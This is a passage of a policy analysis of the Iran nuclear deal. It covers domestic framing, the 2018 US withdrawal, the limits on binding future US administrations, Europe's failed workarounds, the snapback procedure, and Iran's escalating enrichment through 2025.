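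Obama's description of the deal barely mentioned respect for Iran's rights. "Every pathway to a nuclear weapon is cut off," he told Americans, adding that the deal rested on verification rather than trust. Kerry said the idea of sanctioning Iran until it capitulated was a fantasy. Republicans made the opposite complaint to that of the Iranian critics. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, accused Obama of seeking the best deal acceptable to Iran instead of an end to its programme.

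### Whether the wording made a difference

Pollsters working with the University of Maryland telephoned about 1,000 Iranians for each of several surveys. In July 2014, large majorities said Iran should not agree to dismantle half its centrifuges or limit its nuclear research. In August 2015, about three-quarters approved of a deal that put half the working centrifuges out of use and restricted research for a decade.

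The presentation probably explains some of that change, as do hope for an economic recovery and the knowledge that Khamenei had let the deal through. The pollsters also found that some of the support depended on mistakes, because many Iranians wrongly thought the United States had made certain concessions.

Approval then fell to a little over 60% in June 2016, when nearly three-quarters of those surveyed saw no improvement in people's living conditions. By the autumn of 2019 it was a little over 40%. The 2019 figure is hard to interpret because the United States had left the deal by then. The 2016 drop is better evidence, since both sides were still keeping the deal and the main change was disappointment with the sanctions relief. Some people in Iran may not tell a telephone interviewer what they think, but that affects the measured level of support more than the trend.

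Khamenei, not public opinion, decided the matter, and he needed an answer to the hard-liners around him. An agreement from November 2004 is the best test of whether wording alone could provide one. Iran suspended enrichment while it negotiated with the three European governments, and that text also described the suspension as voluntary and added that Iran had no legal obligation to do it. The suspension lasted less than a year because the Europeans wanted it to become permanent. The same wording worked in 2013 and 2015, when Iran kept some of its centrifuges running. Polite language apparently helped Iran's leaders defend a limited programme, but it had not been enough to make them give up enrichment.

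Telling two stories also caused problems, because each government's opponents could read what the other government was telling its own public. In January 2014 Zarif complained on CNN that the White House was portraying the interim deal as a dismantling of Iran's programme, when Iran had not agreed to dismantle anything. Members of Congress who distrusted the deal could quote him. In April 2015 Washington published a fact sheet on the outline agreement that Iranian hard-liners could quote, and Zarif publicly objected to the "spin".

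Some of the Iranian government's claims about the deal caused trouble later. Rouhani had promised that all the economic sanctions would end on the day the deal took effect. When the American primary sanctions stayed, as the text allowed, many Iranians could reasonably feel cheated. In August 2017 Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, pressed for inspections of military sites, and an Iranian government spokesman dismissed the idea as a dream. Annex I of the deal allowed such visits if inspectors had a specific reason. Even with nothing to hide, an Iranian government that had told its public otherwise would have found it awkward to let inspectors in.

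A blunter text might have been impossible to sign, but the negotiators limited the damage by specifying exactly what Iran would do and leaving only the reasons vague. Inspectors could count the centrifuges without settling whether Iran had a right to them.

### The return of zero enrichment in 2025 and 2026

The question of enrichment came back when President Trump reopened talks with Iran in April 2025. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested in an interview that Iran could keep enriching to 3.67%. The next day he said Iran had to stop enrichment and eliminate the programme. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants that June. In July, Trump called Iran "stupid" for insisting on enrichment and pledged to stop it, according to *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026).

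The dispute over enrichment continued after the bombing of Iran's plants. In February 2026, as American forces gathered in the region before the war that began on the 28th, Iranian officials spoke of a "general agreement" on trading nuclear restrictions for sanctions relief. But Bloomberg's *Iran’s Diplomatic Window Is Closing, UN Atomic Watchdog Says* reported that the United States and Israel still wanted all enrichment to end, while Iran insisted on keeping some.

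In April the White House called its opposition to enrichment in Iran a "red line". By May, Weiss reports, Trump was willing to accept a 20-year suspension if Iran gave a "real" guarantee. The change was significant because, unlike a permanent ban, even a long suspension leaves open whether Iran has a right to enrich.

In June the two governments agreed in a memorandum to end the war and negotiate a final deal within 60 days. Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026) prints the transcript of an American official reading it to reporters. Paragraph 8 commits the parties to "discuss the issue of enrichment" and other matters related to Iran's "nuclear needs". The wording resembles that of the 2013 interim deal but gave Iran less, because the interim deal had promised that the final agreement would include an enrichment programme and the memorandum promised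 only to discuss enrichment.

Iran published its own version the same day. Its clause on enrichment has almost the same content (Sio 2026, *Iran releases 14-point draft agreement outlining US deal*). Iran promises not to "develop" nuclear weapons in the American version and not to "produce" them in the Iranian one. The difference could matter in principle, because a country can develop a weapon without producing any, but it may come only from translation.

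In November, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, recalled that fighting had broken out again 15 days after the June memorandum, according to Báo Mới's Vietnamese news report *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ'*. He questioned the value of any deal that could collapse within months.

Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) quoted an anonymous senior Iranian official on 5 November as saying that Washington was reviewing a new proposal. The official added that Iran would discuss it only after the United States had met seven demands. Four days later the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that the United States had agreed to let Iran enrich to 3.67% on its own soil, under a plan from Qatar and Pakistan. The plan would have Iran dilute its 60% uranium, perhaps with another country's help, and talks would begin on letting IAEA inspectors return. Iran would get back $6 billion to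 $9 billion of its frozen money, about as much as the whole 2013 package was worth. *تقرير*, an account of the same report by the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS, adds that Tehran had accepted the 3.67% limit.

The claim about 3.67% comes from Al Arabiya's unnamed sources. Weiss and i24NEWS repeat it without naming an official who confirmed it, so they are not separate evidence. Al Arabiya's earlier reporting on this subject is also a reason for caution. In early June it reported that Iran would send enriched uranium to a third country, which Iran's semi-official Fars agency denied, according to Xinhua's *Iran dismisses uranium transfer claim* (2026). The memorandum that followed set dilution inside Iran as the minimum, which neither required nor ruled out a transfer.

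Iran's public statements in the following days gave the new report little support. On 11 November Mohsen Rezaei, whom Iranian state media identified as secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, vowed not to let "even a single particle" of enriched material leave the country, according to Nigerian Tribune's *Iran vows not to give up ‘a single particle’ of nuclear material*. Iran could keep that vow and still dilute the uranium at home. A statement on 15 November by the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, was harder to reconcile with the report. He said that Iran was not discussing any nuclear details, had not done so, and was "extremely" far from that stage, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026).

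Baghaei's denial and the Reuters report can both be true. Iran may have sent a proposal and refused to discuss it until its demands were met. Mediators may also have asked each side separately about 3.67% enrichment and received encouraging answers that neither wanted to repeat in public. But there is too little evidence to say that the United States had dropped its demand for zero enrichment.

Even a confirmed agreement on 3.67% enrichment would have settled only one of the limits that mattered in 2015. The reports mention no cap on centrifuges or on the stock of low-enriched uranium, and the one-year breakout time had depended on both caps.

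In فيتو's *إيران* (2026), an Egyptian report of 15 November, Baghaei also returns to the old legal argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees Iran's right to enrich, and he describes the American demand as one for Iran to give up peaceful nuclear energy. A country can give up enrichment and still have nuclear energy, since a power station can run on imported fuel. A week later he described the seven demands as rights too. Tehran Times' *Iran’s seven conditions are legitimate rights, not preconditions for talks* lists an end to sanctions and to the American naval blockade among them.

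Araghchi left more room for a bargain. In an interview published on 21 November, he ruled out sending the 60% uranium abroad but believed "a formula can be found" for it, according to JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*. He wanted a "good, honorable and dignified agreement".

It was hard to tell which offers were still open. In the same interview, Araghchi said the June memorandum was off the table, Báo Mới reported, but two days later Baghaei listed carrying it out among Iran's conditions. Araghchi also said in the interview that the United States had rejected Iran's plan to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within two days of getting relief, and that the plan was no longer on offer. On 29 November, he described the two-day plan as still on offer and reported no new developments in the talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi*.

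## Binding the next government, and the American withdrawal of 2018

The word "voluntary", which helped Iran's leaders defend the deal, also applied to the American promises. Iran was to keep its main limits until 2026 or 2031 in exchange for sanctions relief, and the United States would hold four presidential elections before the later date. If, for illustration, each election had a one-in-four chance of producing a president who would leave the deal, the relief had a 32% chance of lasting through all four.

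### A promise that rested on waivers

The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* compares several forms of commitment that the United States makes to other governments. A treaty binds the country under international law and needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement is also binding under international law, but the president makes it without that vote. A political commitment is not legally binding, though a government that breaks one may face political consequences. The Obama administration treated the Iran deal as a political commitment.

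Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, asked why the copy sent to Congress had no signatures. Weybrecht (2015), in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, quotes the department's reply that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. The department said the deal's success would depend instead on verification and on Iran's understanding that the United States could restore sanctions. Both were reasons to expect Iran to comply, but they gave Iran no reason to expect the same of the United States.

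The way Obama lifted the sanctions made leaving easier still. His waivers lasted between 120 days and a year, depending on the statute, so a president who wanted to leave the deal could let them expire. A new president could also reissue the executive orders Obama had revoked. As Weybrecht argues, Obama was only telling Iran how he would use his discretion, and he could hardly take it away from his successors.

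Paragraph 26 of the deal, in the text on The Iran Primer, shows how little the American negotiators could promise. The EU would "refrain from re-introducing or re-imposing" the sanctions it had ended. The United States would make "best efforts in good faith to sustain this JCPOA". On the American side, only "the U.S. Administration" promised not to restore sanctions, acting "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". This promise did not bind Congress, which could pass new sanctions over a president's veto, or the fifty states, some of which had their own laws against investing in Iran. Under paragraph 25, Washington would "actively encourage" state officials to take the new policy into account.

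The administration itself restored the sanctions in 2018, so this careful wording did not excuse the move. But the only penalty in paragraph 26 was Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments.

Some lawyers doubt that the deal was purely political. Jaffer (2019), in *Elements of Its Own Demise*, sides with scholars who think the deal's detailed timetable and rules on breach look like binding obligations. He also quotes Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, who counters that the parties called their measures voluntary and wrote "will" where a treaty would have "shall". Jaffer makes a good case that Obama was trying to constrain later presidents, but that doesn't establish that Obama had the legal power to do so.

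Lawyers disagree more seriously about Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions. The paragraph that ended the old UN sanctions begins with "Decides", so it was binding. But the Council only "calls upon" states to help implement the deal and avoid undermining it. According to the Congressional Research Service, some lawyers read "calls upon" as a request, others as an obligation, and still others as deliberately ambiguous. If it was an obligation, the United States broke international law by withdrawing in 2018. Even then, American courts would probably not have enforced the resolution without an implementing law from Congress.

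### What Congress could and could not stop

In March 2015, during the negotiations, the Republican senator Tom Cotton and 46 colleagues warned Iran's leaders by letter that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen" if Congress had not approved it.

Two months later Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. Obama had threatened to veto the bill but gave way. The law made him submit the deal to Congress and barred him from waiving sanctions during a 60-day review. If Congress passed a resolution of disapproval in that time and overrode his veto, he could not lift the sanctions. The law also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued relief was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done.

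In September 2015 the House rejected a resolution approving the deal by 269 votes to 162, as Davenport (2015) reports in *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal*. In the Senate, opponents needed 60 votes to end debate on a resolution of disapproval but got 58, with 42 against, according to the Arms Control Association's *Measure to Disapprove Iran Deal Blocked in Senate*. Two more attempts that month failed, and the deal went ahead.

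The table treats those votes as a count of the deal's supporters and compares them with what each legal route would have required.

| Route | Votes the deal needed | Votes it had |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | 42 |
| Law approving the deal | 60 senators to end debate, and about 216 in the House | 42 and 162 |
| Stopping disapproval in the Senate | 41 senators | 42 |
| Sustaining a veto | 34 senators, or just over a third of the House | 42 or 162 |

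Jaffer, the review law's main author, blames the withdrawal partly on Obama's decision to exclude Congress. He argues that the votes against the deal in both houses deprived it of legitimacy and made it easier for the next president to abandon. He calls those majorities bipartisan, though only four Democrats in the Senate and 25 in the House joined the Republicans, according to Davenport. His argument still helps explain why leaving was easy for a Republican president. But the table shows that Obama could not have won approval for this deal in any form. He would have needed another 25 senators for a treaty, and Iran might well have refused the terms that might have won them over, such as permanent limits. Realistically, he could either accept a fragile deal or pursue a different negotiation with no certain result.

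### How the United States left

Donald Trump campaigned against the deal in 2016 but kept it for more than a year after taking office. He certified Iran's compliance twice in 2017 and continued to waive the sanctions, partly because several senior advisers wanted to stay in the deal.

On 13 October 2017 Trump refused to renew his certification of the deal because, he said in the speech reproduced in The Iran Primer's *Trump Speech on Iran*, the sanctions relief was not "appropriate and proportionate". The United States remained in the deal, but the refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions by a fast procedure. Congress, with Republican majorities in both houses, let the deadline pass on 12 December.

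Trump had also asked for changes to the deal itself. All the other parties refused, according to The Strategist's *Trump’s Iran ultimatum*. On 12 January 2018 he waived the sanctions once more and called it "a last chance". The White House statement from that day has four demands for a new American law:

- Iran must allow immediate inspections at every site the inspectors asked to see.
- Iran must never come close to having a nuclear weapon.
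- These provisions must have no expiry date, and American nuclear sanctions would return automatically if Iran broke them.
- The law must treat long-range missiles as inseparable from nuclear weapons and punish Iran for developing or testing them.

Trump wanted France, Germany and the United Kingdom to sign a supplemental agreement along similar lines. *Trump issues ultimatum to 'fix' Iran nuclear deal* (Holland, 2018) reported that he gave them 120 days, until 12 May, when the next sanctions waivers were due.

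European and American diplomats met repeatedly that spring and by most accounts came close to agreeing on missiles and inspections, but they could not agree on the sunset clauses. The deal itself would let Iran run more than 5,060 centrifuges from January 2026, and if the Western governments agreed in advance to punish Iran for doing so, Iran could fairly call that a breach. The Europeans were willing to seek new limits for the later years, but they wanted to negotiate them with Iran.

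In March and April Trump replaced his secretary of state and his national security adviser, who had both favoured staying in the deal, with Pompeo and John Bolton, both strong critics of it. In the two weeks before the withdrawal, French President Emmanuel Macron, German Chancellor Angela Merkel and the British foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, travelled to Washington to argue for staying. On 8 May Trump announced the withdrawal and promised "the highest level of economic sanction" (Finnegan 2018, *Trump announces US withdrawing from Iran nuclear deal*). He had not used the deal's procedure for complaints.

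The US Treasury gave companies time to wind up their business with Iran, 90 days for some kinds and 180 for others.

| Wind-down period | Sanctions back from | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 7 August 2018 | Dollar banknotes, gold, metals, cars, Iranian government debt |
| 180 days | 5 November 2018 | Oil, shipping, ports, insurance, the central bank |

The Treasury cancelled the licences for selling airliners to Iran. By early November, all the American sanctions that the deal had suspended were in force again.

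### The case for leaving, and the reply

Trump's main argument, in the speech reproduced in The Iran Primer's *Exiting the Deal Part 1*, was that "even if Iran fully complies", it could soon be on the verge of a bomb because the limits would expire. A White House fact sheet said the deal would "at best" delay Iran's ability to pursue nuclear weapons. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had gone further the previous October. According to the White House's *What They Are Saying* (2017), he was certain that an unchanged deal would give Iran an arsenal of nuclear weapons within a few years.

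Opponents also objected to what the deal left out. In the White House's *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018), Trump spent a single sentence on nuclear weapons before turning to Iran's missiles, which could carry a nuclear warhead, and its support for militias such as Hezbollah. On the militias, he had argued in October 2017 that the deal was supposed to contribute to "regional and international peace and security" and that Iran was violating its spirit. The quoted phrase comes from the deal's preface, but the parties only "anticipate" that contribution, and Iran made no promise about its allies.

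Finally, Trump believed that pressure would produce a better deal. He thought Obama had lifted the sanctions just before Iran's government would have collapsed. The White House's *President Trump Says the Iran Deal is Defective at Its Core* said a new agreement would require "real commitments" and listed eight things it had to contain, including an end to Iran's nuclear-capable missiles. The Center for Israel Education (2018), which reprints the list, considered some of the eight realistic and others "only aspirational".

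Defenders of the deal usually replied that it was working. The IAEA had found that Iran kept to the limits, apart from the two small excesses of heavy water, and it kept reporting much the same for a year after the Americans left. Trump had accused Iran of "multiple violations". In remarks collected by The Iran Primer, an interviewer asked his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, whether Iran was in technical compliance or had committed violations. Tillerson answered that it was "really both" and gave the heavy water as one example. The Iranian archive that Netanyahu presented in April 2018 showed no breach of the limits on enrichment either.

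The inspectors' findings refuted most of the accusations of cheating but did not answer the objection that the deal's limits would expire. A better answer to that objection is that leaving the deal made the problem arrive sooner. The cap on centrifuges was to last until January 2026, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. Trump could have stayed in, kept the threat of sanctions and spent the intervening years negotiating longer limits. His supporters reasonably replied that the threat would weaken as European companies invested in Iran and their governments had more to lose, but that investment was still small in 2018.

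### Iran's economy after 2018

In the year before the sanctions returned, Iran exported about 2.5 million barrels of crude a day. In November 2018 the United States gave eight buyers, including China, India and Turkey, temporary permission to keep importing some of it, then ended the exemptions in May 2019. By the second half of that year most estimates put exports at half a million barrels a day or less, though exact figures were impossible because many tankers had switched off their tracking signals. At $60 a barrel, a fall of 2 million barrels a day would cost Iran about $44 billion a year.

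Iran's economy had been growing at about 4%. It then shrank for two years, by roughly 6% and then 7% according to early IMF estimates, though the IMF later revised these to smaller falls. Inflation rose from about 10% to more than 30%, and the rial lost over half its open-market value in 2018. Weak banks and poor economic management contributed, but both problems also existed during the recovery, so the sanctions probably explain most of the reversal.

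Large companies left Iran before they had to. The French oil company Total had signed a contract in 2017 for a project worth almost $5 billion to develop part of South Pars, Iran's giant gas field. A week after the American withdrawal, it announced that it would pull out unless Washington gave it a specific exemption. It explained that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing and that Americans held over 30% of its shares. Renault, Daimler, Peugeot's parent company and the shipping line Maersk also stopped or wound down their business in Iran. SWIFT, the payment messaging network, cut off many Iranian banks in November 2018.

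This pressure was supposed to produce a better deal. Iran's exports fell to less than half their level in 2013, when it agreed to the interim deal, yet its government neither collapsed nor accepted Trump's terms. In 2013 the six powers had combined sanctions with an offer to let Iran keep some enrichment. In May 2018 Pompeo, by then secretary of state, set out twelve demands that included ending enrichment altogether. The comparison suggests that pressure worked in 2013 partly because Iran had an acceptable way to end it.

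Supporters of the policy can object that it never got a full trial. President Biden took office in January 2021, and over the next few years Iran's oil exports recovered to well over a million barrels a day, most of them sold at a discount to small Chinese refineries. Longer or stricter enforcement might have achieved more. But Trump resumed the policy in 2025, and by late 2026, after two rounds of bombing and a war, he still had no replacement for the deal.

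### Why Europe could not keep the relief flowing

The EU, France, Germany and the United Kingdom wanted to preserve the deal by ensuring that Iran still benefited from it. They asked Washington to exempt European companies from its sanctions, and when Washington refused, they tried two measures of their own.

The blocking statute is a 1996 regulation that the EU updated in August 2018 to cover the returning American sanctions. It forbids European companies to comply with the American laws it lists, stops European courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for their losses. A company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying the American laws can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

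Total's case shows why the EU's blocking statute changed so little. The company risked losing its American banks if it stayed in Iran and a fine under the statute if it left. Each EU country sets its own fines, and Germany's maximum was €500,000, while BNP Paribas had agreed to pay the Americans almost $9 billion. European authorities also had to show why a company had left, and the company could say that Iran had become a bad investment. In 2021, three years after the large companies had left, the EU's highest court ruled that if the evidence suggested a company had left because of American sanctions, the company had to prove it had another reason.

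The statute worked better in the 1990s, when Total was also investing in South Pars. In 1998 President Clinton waived the American sanctions on that project as part of a settlement with the EU. The statute had given the Europeans something to bargain with, and Clinton, unlike Trump, wanted to avoid a trade dispute.

The second instrument was a company called INSTEX, which the three European governments set up in Paris in January 2019 so that companies could trade with Iran without moving money into or out of the country. If a French firm sells €1 million of medicine to an Iranian hospital and a German firm buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian farmer, the German firm pays the French firm through INSTEX. A sister company in Iran arranges for the hospital to pay the farmer. Both sellers are paid, and no money passes through an American bank.

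Under this method, Europeans could sell to Iran only as much as other Europeans bought from it. Europe had mostly bought oil, and its refiners stopped buying for fear of American sanctions. EU imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to less than €1 billion in 2019, which left few payments to match against European exports. INSTEX also began with food and medicine, which the American sanctions already exempted. It therefore helped with banks' reluctance to handle exempt trade but restored none of the trade that the sanctions had stopped.

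INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods worth about €500,000 in March 2020. Iran's oil and gas exports had earned that much about every five minutes in 2017/18. INSTEX's owners closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing it. Macron had proposed in 2019 to lend Iran $15 billion against future oil sales, but this too depended on American permission, which Washington never gave.

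European governments could have done more with public money, for example by having a state-owned bank with no American business buy the oil. The European Commission cleared the way for the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, to work in Iran, but the bank raises money on world markets, including in dollars, and its president refused to put that funding at risk. No European government was willing to expose its own institutions to American sanctions to protect Iran's oil revenue.

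### What could have bound Washington

In April 2021, after Biden took office, the parties began talks in Vienna on restoring the deal. Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again. American negotiators told the Iranians that the US system had no way to give one. In October 2021 Biden promised to stay in the deal for as long as Iran complied, but he could commit the United States only for his own presidency.

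A treaty would have been only slightly harder to leave. President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and President George W. Bush ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. Members of Congress sued both times, but the courts dismissed the cases without deciding whether a president can end a treaty alone. Koh's *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* lists the agreements that Trump's first administration announced it was leaving, including a treaty with Iran.

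In July 2018 Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the returning sanctions, relying on the 1955 Treaty of Amity, which the Senate had approved. On 3 October the court ordered the United States to allow humanitarian goods and parts needed for the safety of civil aircraft to reach Iran. Secretary of State Pompeo announced the same day that the United States was ending the treaty.

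Treaties can still delay a president's exit, because many require notice. The Paris Agreement on climate change, which Obama joined without a Senate vote, did not let a country complete its exit until four years after it came into force. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, and the exit took effect in November 2020. Waiting was easy for him because the agreement did not force him to cut emissions. The Iran deal had no notice period, and Trump would have found it much harder to keep waiving sanctions for years after denouncing the deal.

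Repealing the sanctions laws could have bound the next president more firmly than a treaty, because a president could not then have restored those sanctions by letting a waiver expire. But presidents also have emergency powers to impose sanctions by executive order, so Congress would have had to restrict those as well, and a later Congress could have undone both steps. In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, Koh argues that Congress should take part even in leaving a political agreement such as the Iran deal. Congress has since done something similar for one treaty, barring presidents in December 2023 from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Nobody has tested the ban in court, and NATO has far more support in Congress than Iran does.

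In February 2022 Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, suggested that Congress could at least issue a political statement in support of the deal, but Biden could not get even that from Congress.

Commercial stakes instead give voters and companies in the other country a reason to object to a withdrawal. The 2015 deal created very few in the United States, because the primary sanctions still kept most American companies out of Iran. Boeing was the main exception. Its order for 80 aircraft was worth more than $16 billion at list prices, but it was a small part of a backlog of over 5,000, and the company did not fight for the order in public. The firms with the most to lose were European. In October 2017 Trump told reporters that he had answered Macron's plea to stay in the deal with "Take their money; enjoy yourselves." Letting American oil companies into Iran in 2016 might have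 created a lobby for the deal, but Congress would have resisted, and Iran's hard-liners did not want them.

Having to pay compensation would make leaving the deal expensive. Iran asked for compensation for its losses since 2018 and, according to press reports of the talks, for any future withdrawal. A promise to pay later would be worth little, because Congress controls the money and would be very unlikely to vote to send any to Tehran. The parties would have to deposit the money in advance with someone outside Washington's reach, which is difficult, as events in 2023 showed. That year the United States let $6 billion of Iran's oil money move from South Korea to Qatar for humanitarian purchases, as part of a prisoner exchange. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, American and Qatari officials agreed to keep Iran from using it. Even the full $6 billion would have covered less than two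 months of the oil revenue that Iran lost in 2019.

The remaining option was a guarantee that Iran could enforce itself, without help from any court or Congress. In the Vienna talks it wanted to store its advanced centrifuges under IAEA seal instead of destroying them, so that it could restart quickly if the Americans left. But the same machines would shorten the breakout time if Iran was the one to cheat. Stored centrifuges were also an imperfect deterrent. Iran had kept thousands of them under the 2015 deal, and they did not stop Trump, who thought he could answer any expansion with more pressure.

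The negotiators also looked for ways to protect companies. The 2015 deal already barred returning UN sanctions from applying retroactively to contracts signed while they were lifted, but it had no such rule for an American withdrawal. Iranian officials claimed in August 2022 that a draft would exempt foreign companies from American sanctions for two and a half years after any new exit. A president willing to abandon the whole deal could have abandoned that exemption too, although breaking a specific promise to European and Asian companies would have done more harm to his relations with their governments.

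The talks stalled that September. Iran had asked for stronger guarantees and for an end to the IAEA's inquiry into its undeclared sites, and the Western governments rejected both. Iran's fear that a later president would leave the deal was realistic, because Trump returned to office in January 2025, 29 months after the August draft. But even without a guarantee, Iran would have earned about $100 billion more if the deal had let it sell an extra 1.5 million barrels a day at $80 for those 29 months. In exchange, it would have had to give up most of its enriched uranium and stop using its best centrifuges, and its leaders evidently thought the uranium and centrifuges would protect them better than an American promise.

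## Answering a breach, from Iran's first steps in 2019 to the war of 2026

After the United States withdrew from the 2015 deal, Iran responded by enriching the uranium that it refused to give up in 2022. The deal had a procedure for settling complaints, but the negotiators had designed it mainly to let the other parties punish Iran for cheating.

### The 65-day clock

Paragraph 36 of the *JCPOA* allowed any participant that thought another was breaking its commitments to complain to the Joint Commission. If nobody extended the deadlines, the complaint could go through four steps in 65 days.

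| Who considers the complaint | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| Joint Commission | 15 |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board, or both at once | 15 |
| Joint Commission again, with the board's opinion | 5 |
| Security Council | 30 |

The advisory board had three members, one from each side of the dispute and one independent, and its opinion was not binding. The commission and the ministers each had 15 days, which they could extend only by consensus.

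A complainant that was still unsatisfied after the first 35 days, and considered the problem "significant non-performance", could stop keeping its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both. The deal doesn't define that phrase, and no court or panel was assigned to decide whether the complaint was true. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, it was enough that the complaining government "believes" the complaint.

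Sixty-five days was well short of a one-year breakout time, but it was too long once Iran had uranium enriched to 60%. By Holdren's figures, even a modest plant needs only about ten days to turn that uranium into enough weapon-grade material for a bomb.

### A vote to continue the relief

An ordinary Security Council decision needs votes from nine of the 15 members and no veto from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia or China. If restoring the sanctions had required such a vote, Russia or China could have blocked it.

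The negotiators therefore agreed that, after a complaint, the Council would vote on whether to *continue* lifting the sanctions rather than on whether to restore them. If a resolution to continue did not pass within 30 days, the old sanctions would return, so an American, British or French veto would restore them. If no member proposed the resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to, so nobody could prevent a vote by refusing to propose one. Diplomats called the procedure snapback.

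In effect, Russia and China gave up their vetoes over these sanctions in advance. But snapback could only restore all six earlier resolutions together, including the 2006 order to stop enriching uranium, so it was far too severe a response to a small breach such as an extra tonne of heavy water. The complaining government could still call it off within the 30 days if Iran fixed the problem.

The Western governments also had a milder remedy under paragraph 36, which let them withhold their own commitments "in whole or in part". The EU and the United Kingdom did this in October 2023, when they kept missile and nuclear restrictions that they were due to end on Transition Day.

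Snapback, the power to restore the sanctions, was also due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025.

### Iran's only remedy

Iran could use the same complaints procedure, but had much less to gain from it. The resolution names Iran as a participant, so in principle it could have notified the Council that the United States had broken the deal. The Council would then have voted on whether to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted. If the vote had failed, the sanctions would have returned, penalizing Iran for an American breach.

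Iran's real remedy was to stop keeping its own limits, as it had warned in paragraph 26.

This imbalance caused little trouble while Iran was the only likely offender. But when the United States openly broke its promises by leaving the deal in 2018, no step in the procedure could penalize it. Iran could respond only by enriching more uranium. Inspectors would measure and report that enrichment, giving France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) grounds to use snapback to restore UN sanctions on Iran.

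The parties disagreed over whether Iran's later steps were breaches. Iran said it was using its rights under paragraphs 26 and 36. In January 2020 the E3 replied that Iran had never properly started the dispute procedure and had no legal grounds for reducing its compliance. Iran had the better case on paragraph 26, which requires no procedure. But that paragraph only records what Iran said it would do and doesn't show that the other parties agreed it could.

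### From a year of waiting to 60%

For a year after the withdrawal, Iran stayed within its limits. It complained to the Joint Commission in May 2018, and that July the remaining parties' foreign ministers promised to help it keep exporting oil. European attempts to fulfill that promise achieved very little.

In early May 2019 the United States made it harder for Iran to stay under the caps on its enriched uranium and heavy water. It threatened sanctions on anyone who took Iran's surplus enriched uranium in exchange for natural uranium, or who stored its surplus heavy water. Iran had relied on such exports to stay under both caps. On 8 May, a year after the US withdrawal, President Rouhani announced that Iran would stop observing the caps and gave the other parties 60 days to restore its oil and banking relief. He set a new deadline after each step until January 2020.

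| Date | Iran's step | What the deal allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Stock of enriched uranium reaches 205 kg | 202.8 kg |
| 8 July 2019 | Inspectors confirm enrichment above 3.67%, soon about 4.5% | 3.67% |
| September 2019 | Drops the limits on centrifuge research | A few test machines |
| November 2019 | Enriches uranium at Fordow | None there until 2031 |
| 5 January 2020 | Drops the limit on the number of centrifuges | 5,060 |
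| 4 January 2021 | Enriches to 20% | 3.67% |
| 23 February 2021 | Stops the deal's extra monitoring and the Additional Protocol | Both in force |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60% | 3.67% |

Iran's steps in 2019 look like an attempt to pressure Europe without destroying the deal. Iran first exceeded the limit on its enriched uranium stock by only about 2 kilograms, announced each step in advance, and let inspectors keep their full access. Rouhani's government also promised to reverse every step if sanctions relief returned, which would have been fairly easy at that stage. But by November 2020 the stock had reached about 2,440 kilograms, 12 times the limit.

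Iran's steps in 2021 were harder to reverse and brought it closer to a weapon, and most of them followed an attack. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's old weapons programme. Within days parliament passed a law requiring Iran to enrich uranium to 20% and to limit monitoring if sanctions stayed in place. On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and less than a week later Iran began enriching to 60%. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks.

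The attacks help explain Iran's timing, but nothing forced it to enrich uranium to 60%. Iran had no civilian reactor that needed fuel enriched to that level. The Brazilian newspaper Diario de Pernambuco reported in November 2026 (*Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã*) that Iran has since cited nuclear-powered ships and submarines, but Iran has never built one.

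Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure what they produced. But from February 2021 they could no longer keep track of centrifuge rotors or see camera footage from the centrifuge workshops. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran, Iran removed 27 cameras. The inspectors therefore knew how much enriched uranium Iran had declared, but not how many centrifuges it had made.

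Iran seems to have adjusted its production of uranium enriched to 60% according to its relations with Washington. The stock was about 122 kilograms in August 2023 and about the same in February 2024, after an informal easing of tension that included the prisoner exchange. It then grew quickly, from 182 kilograms in October 2024 to 409 kilograms in May 2025. The enrichment still served as pressure, but it also gave Iran most of what it would need for a bomb.

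### The American attempt to restore sanctions in 2020

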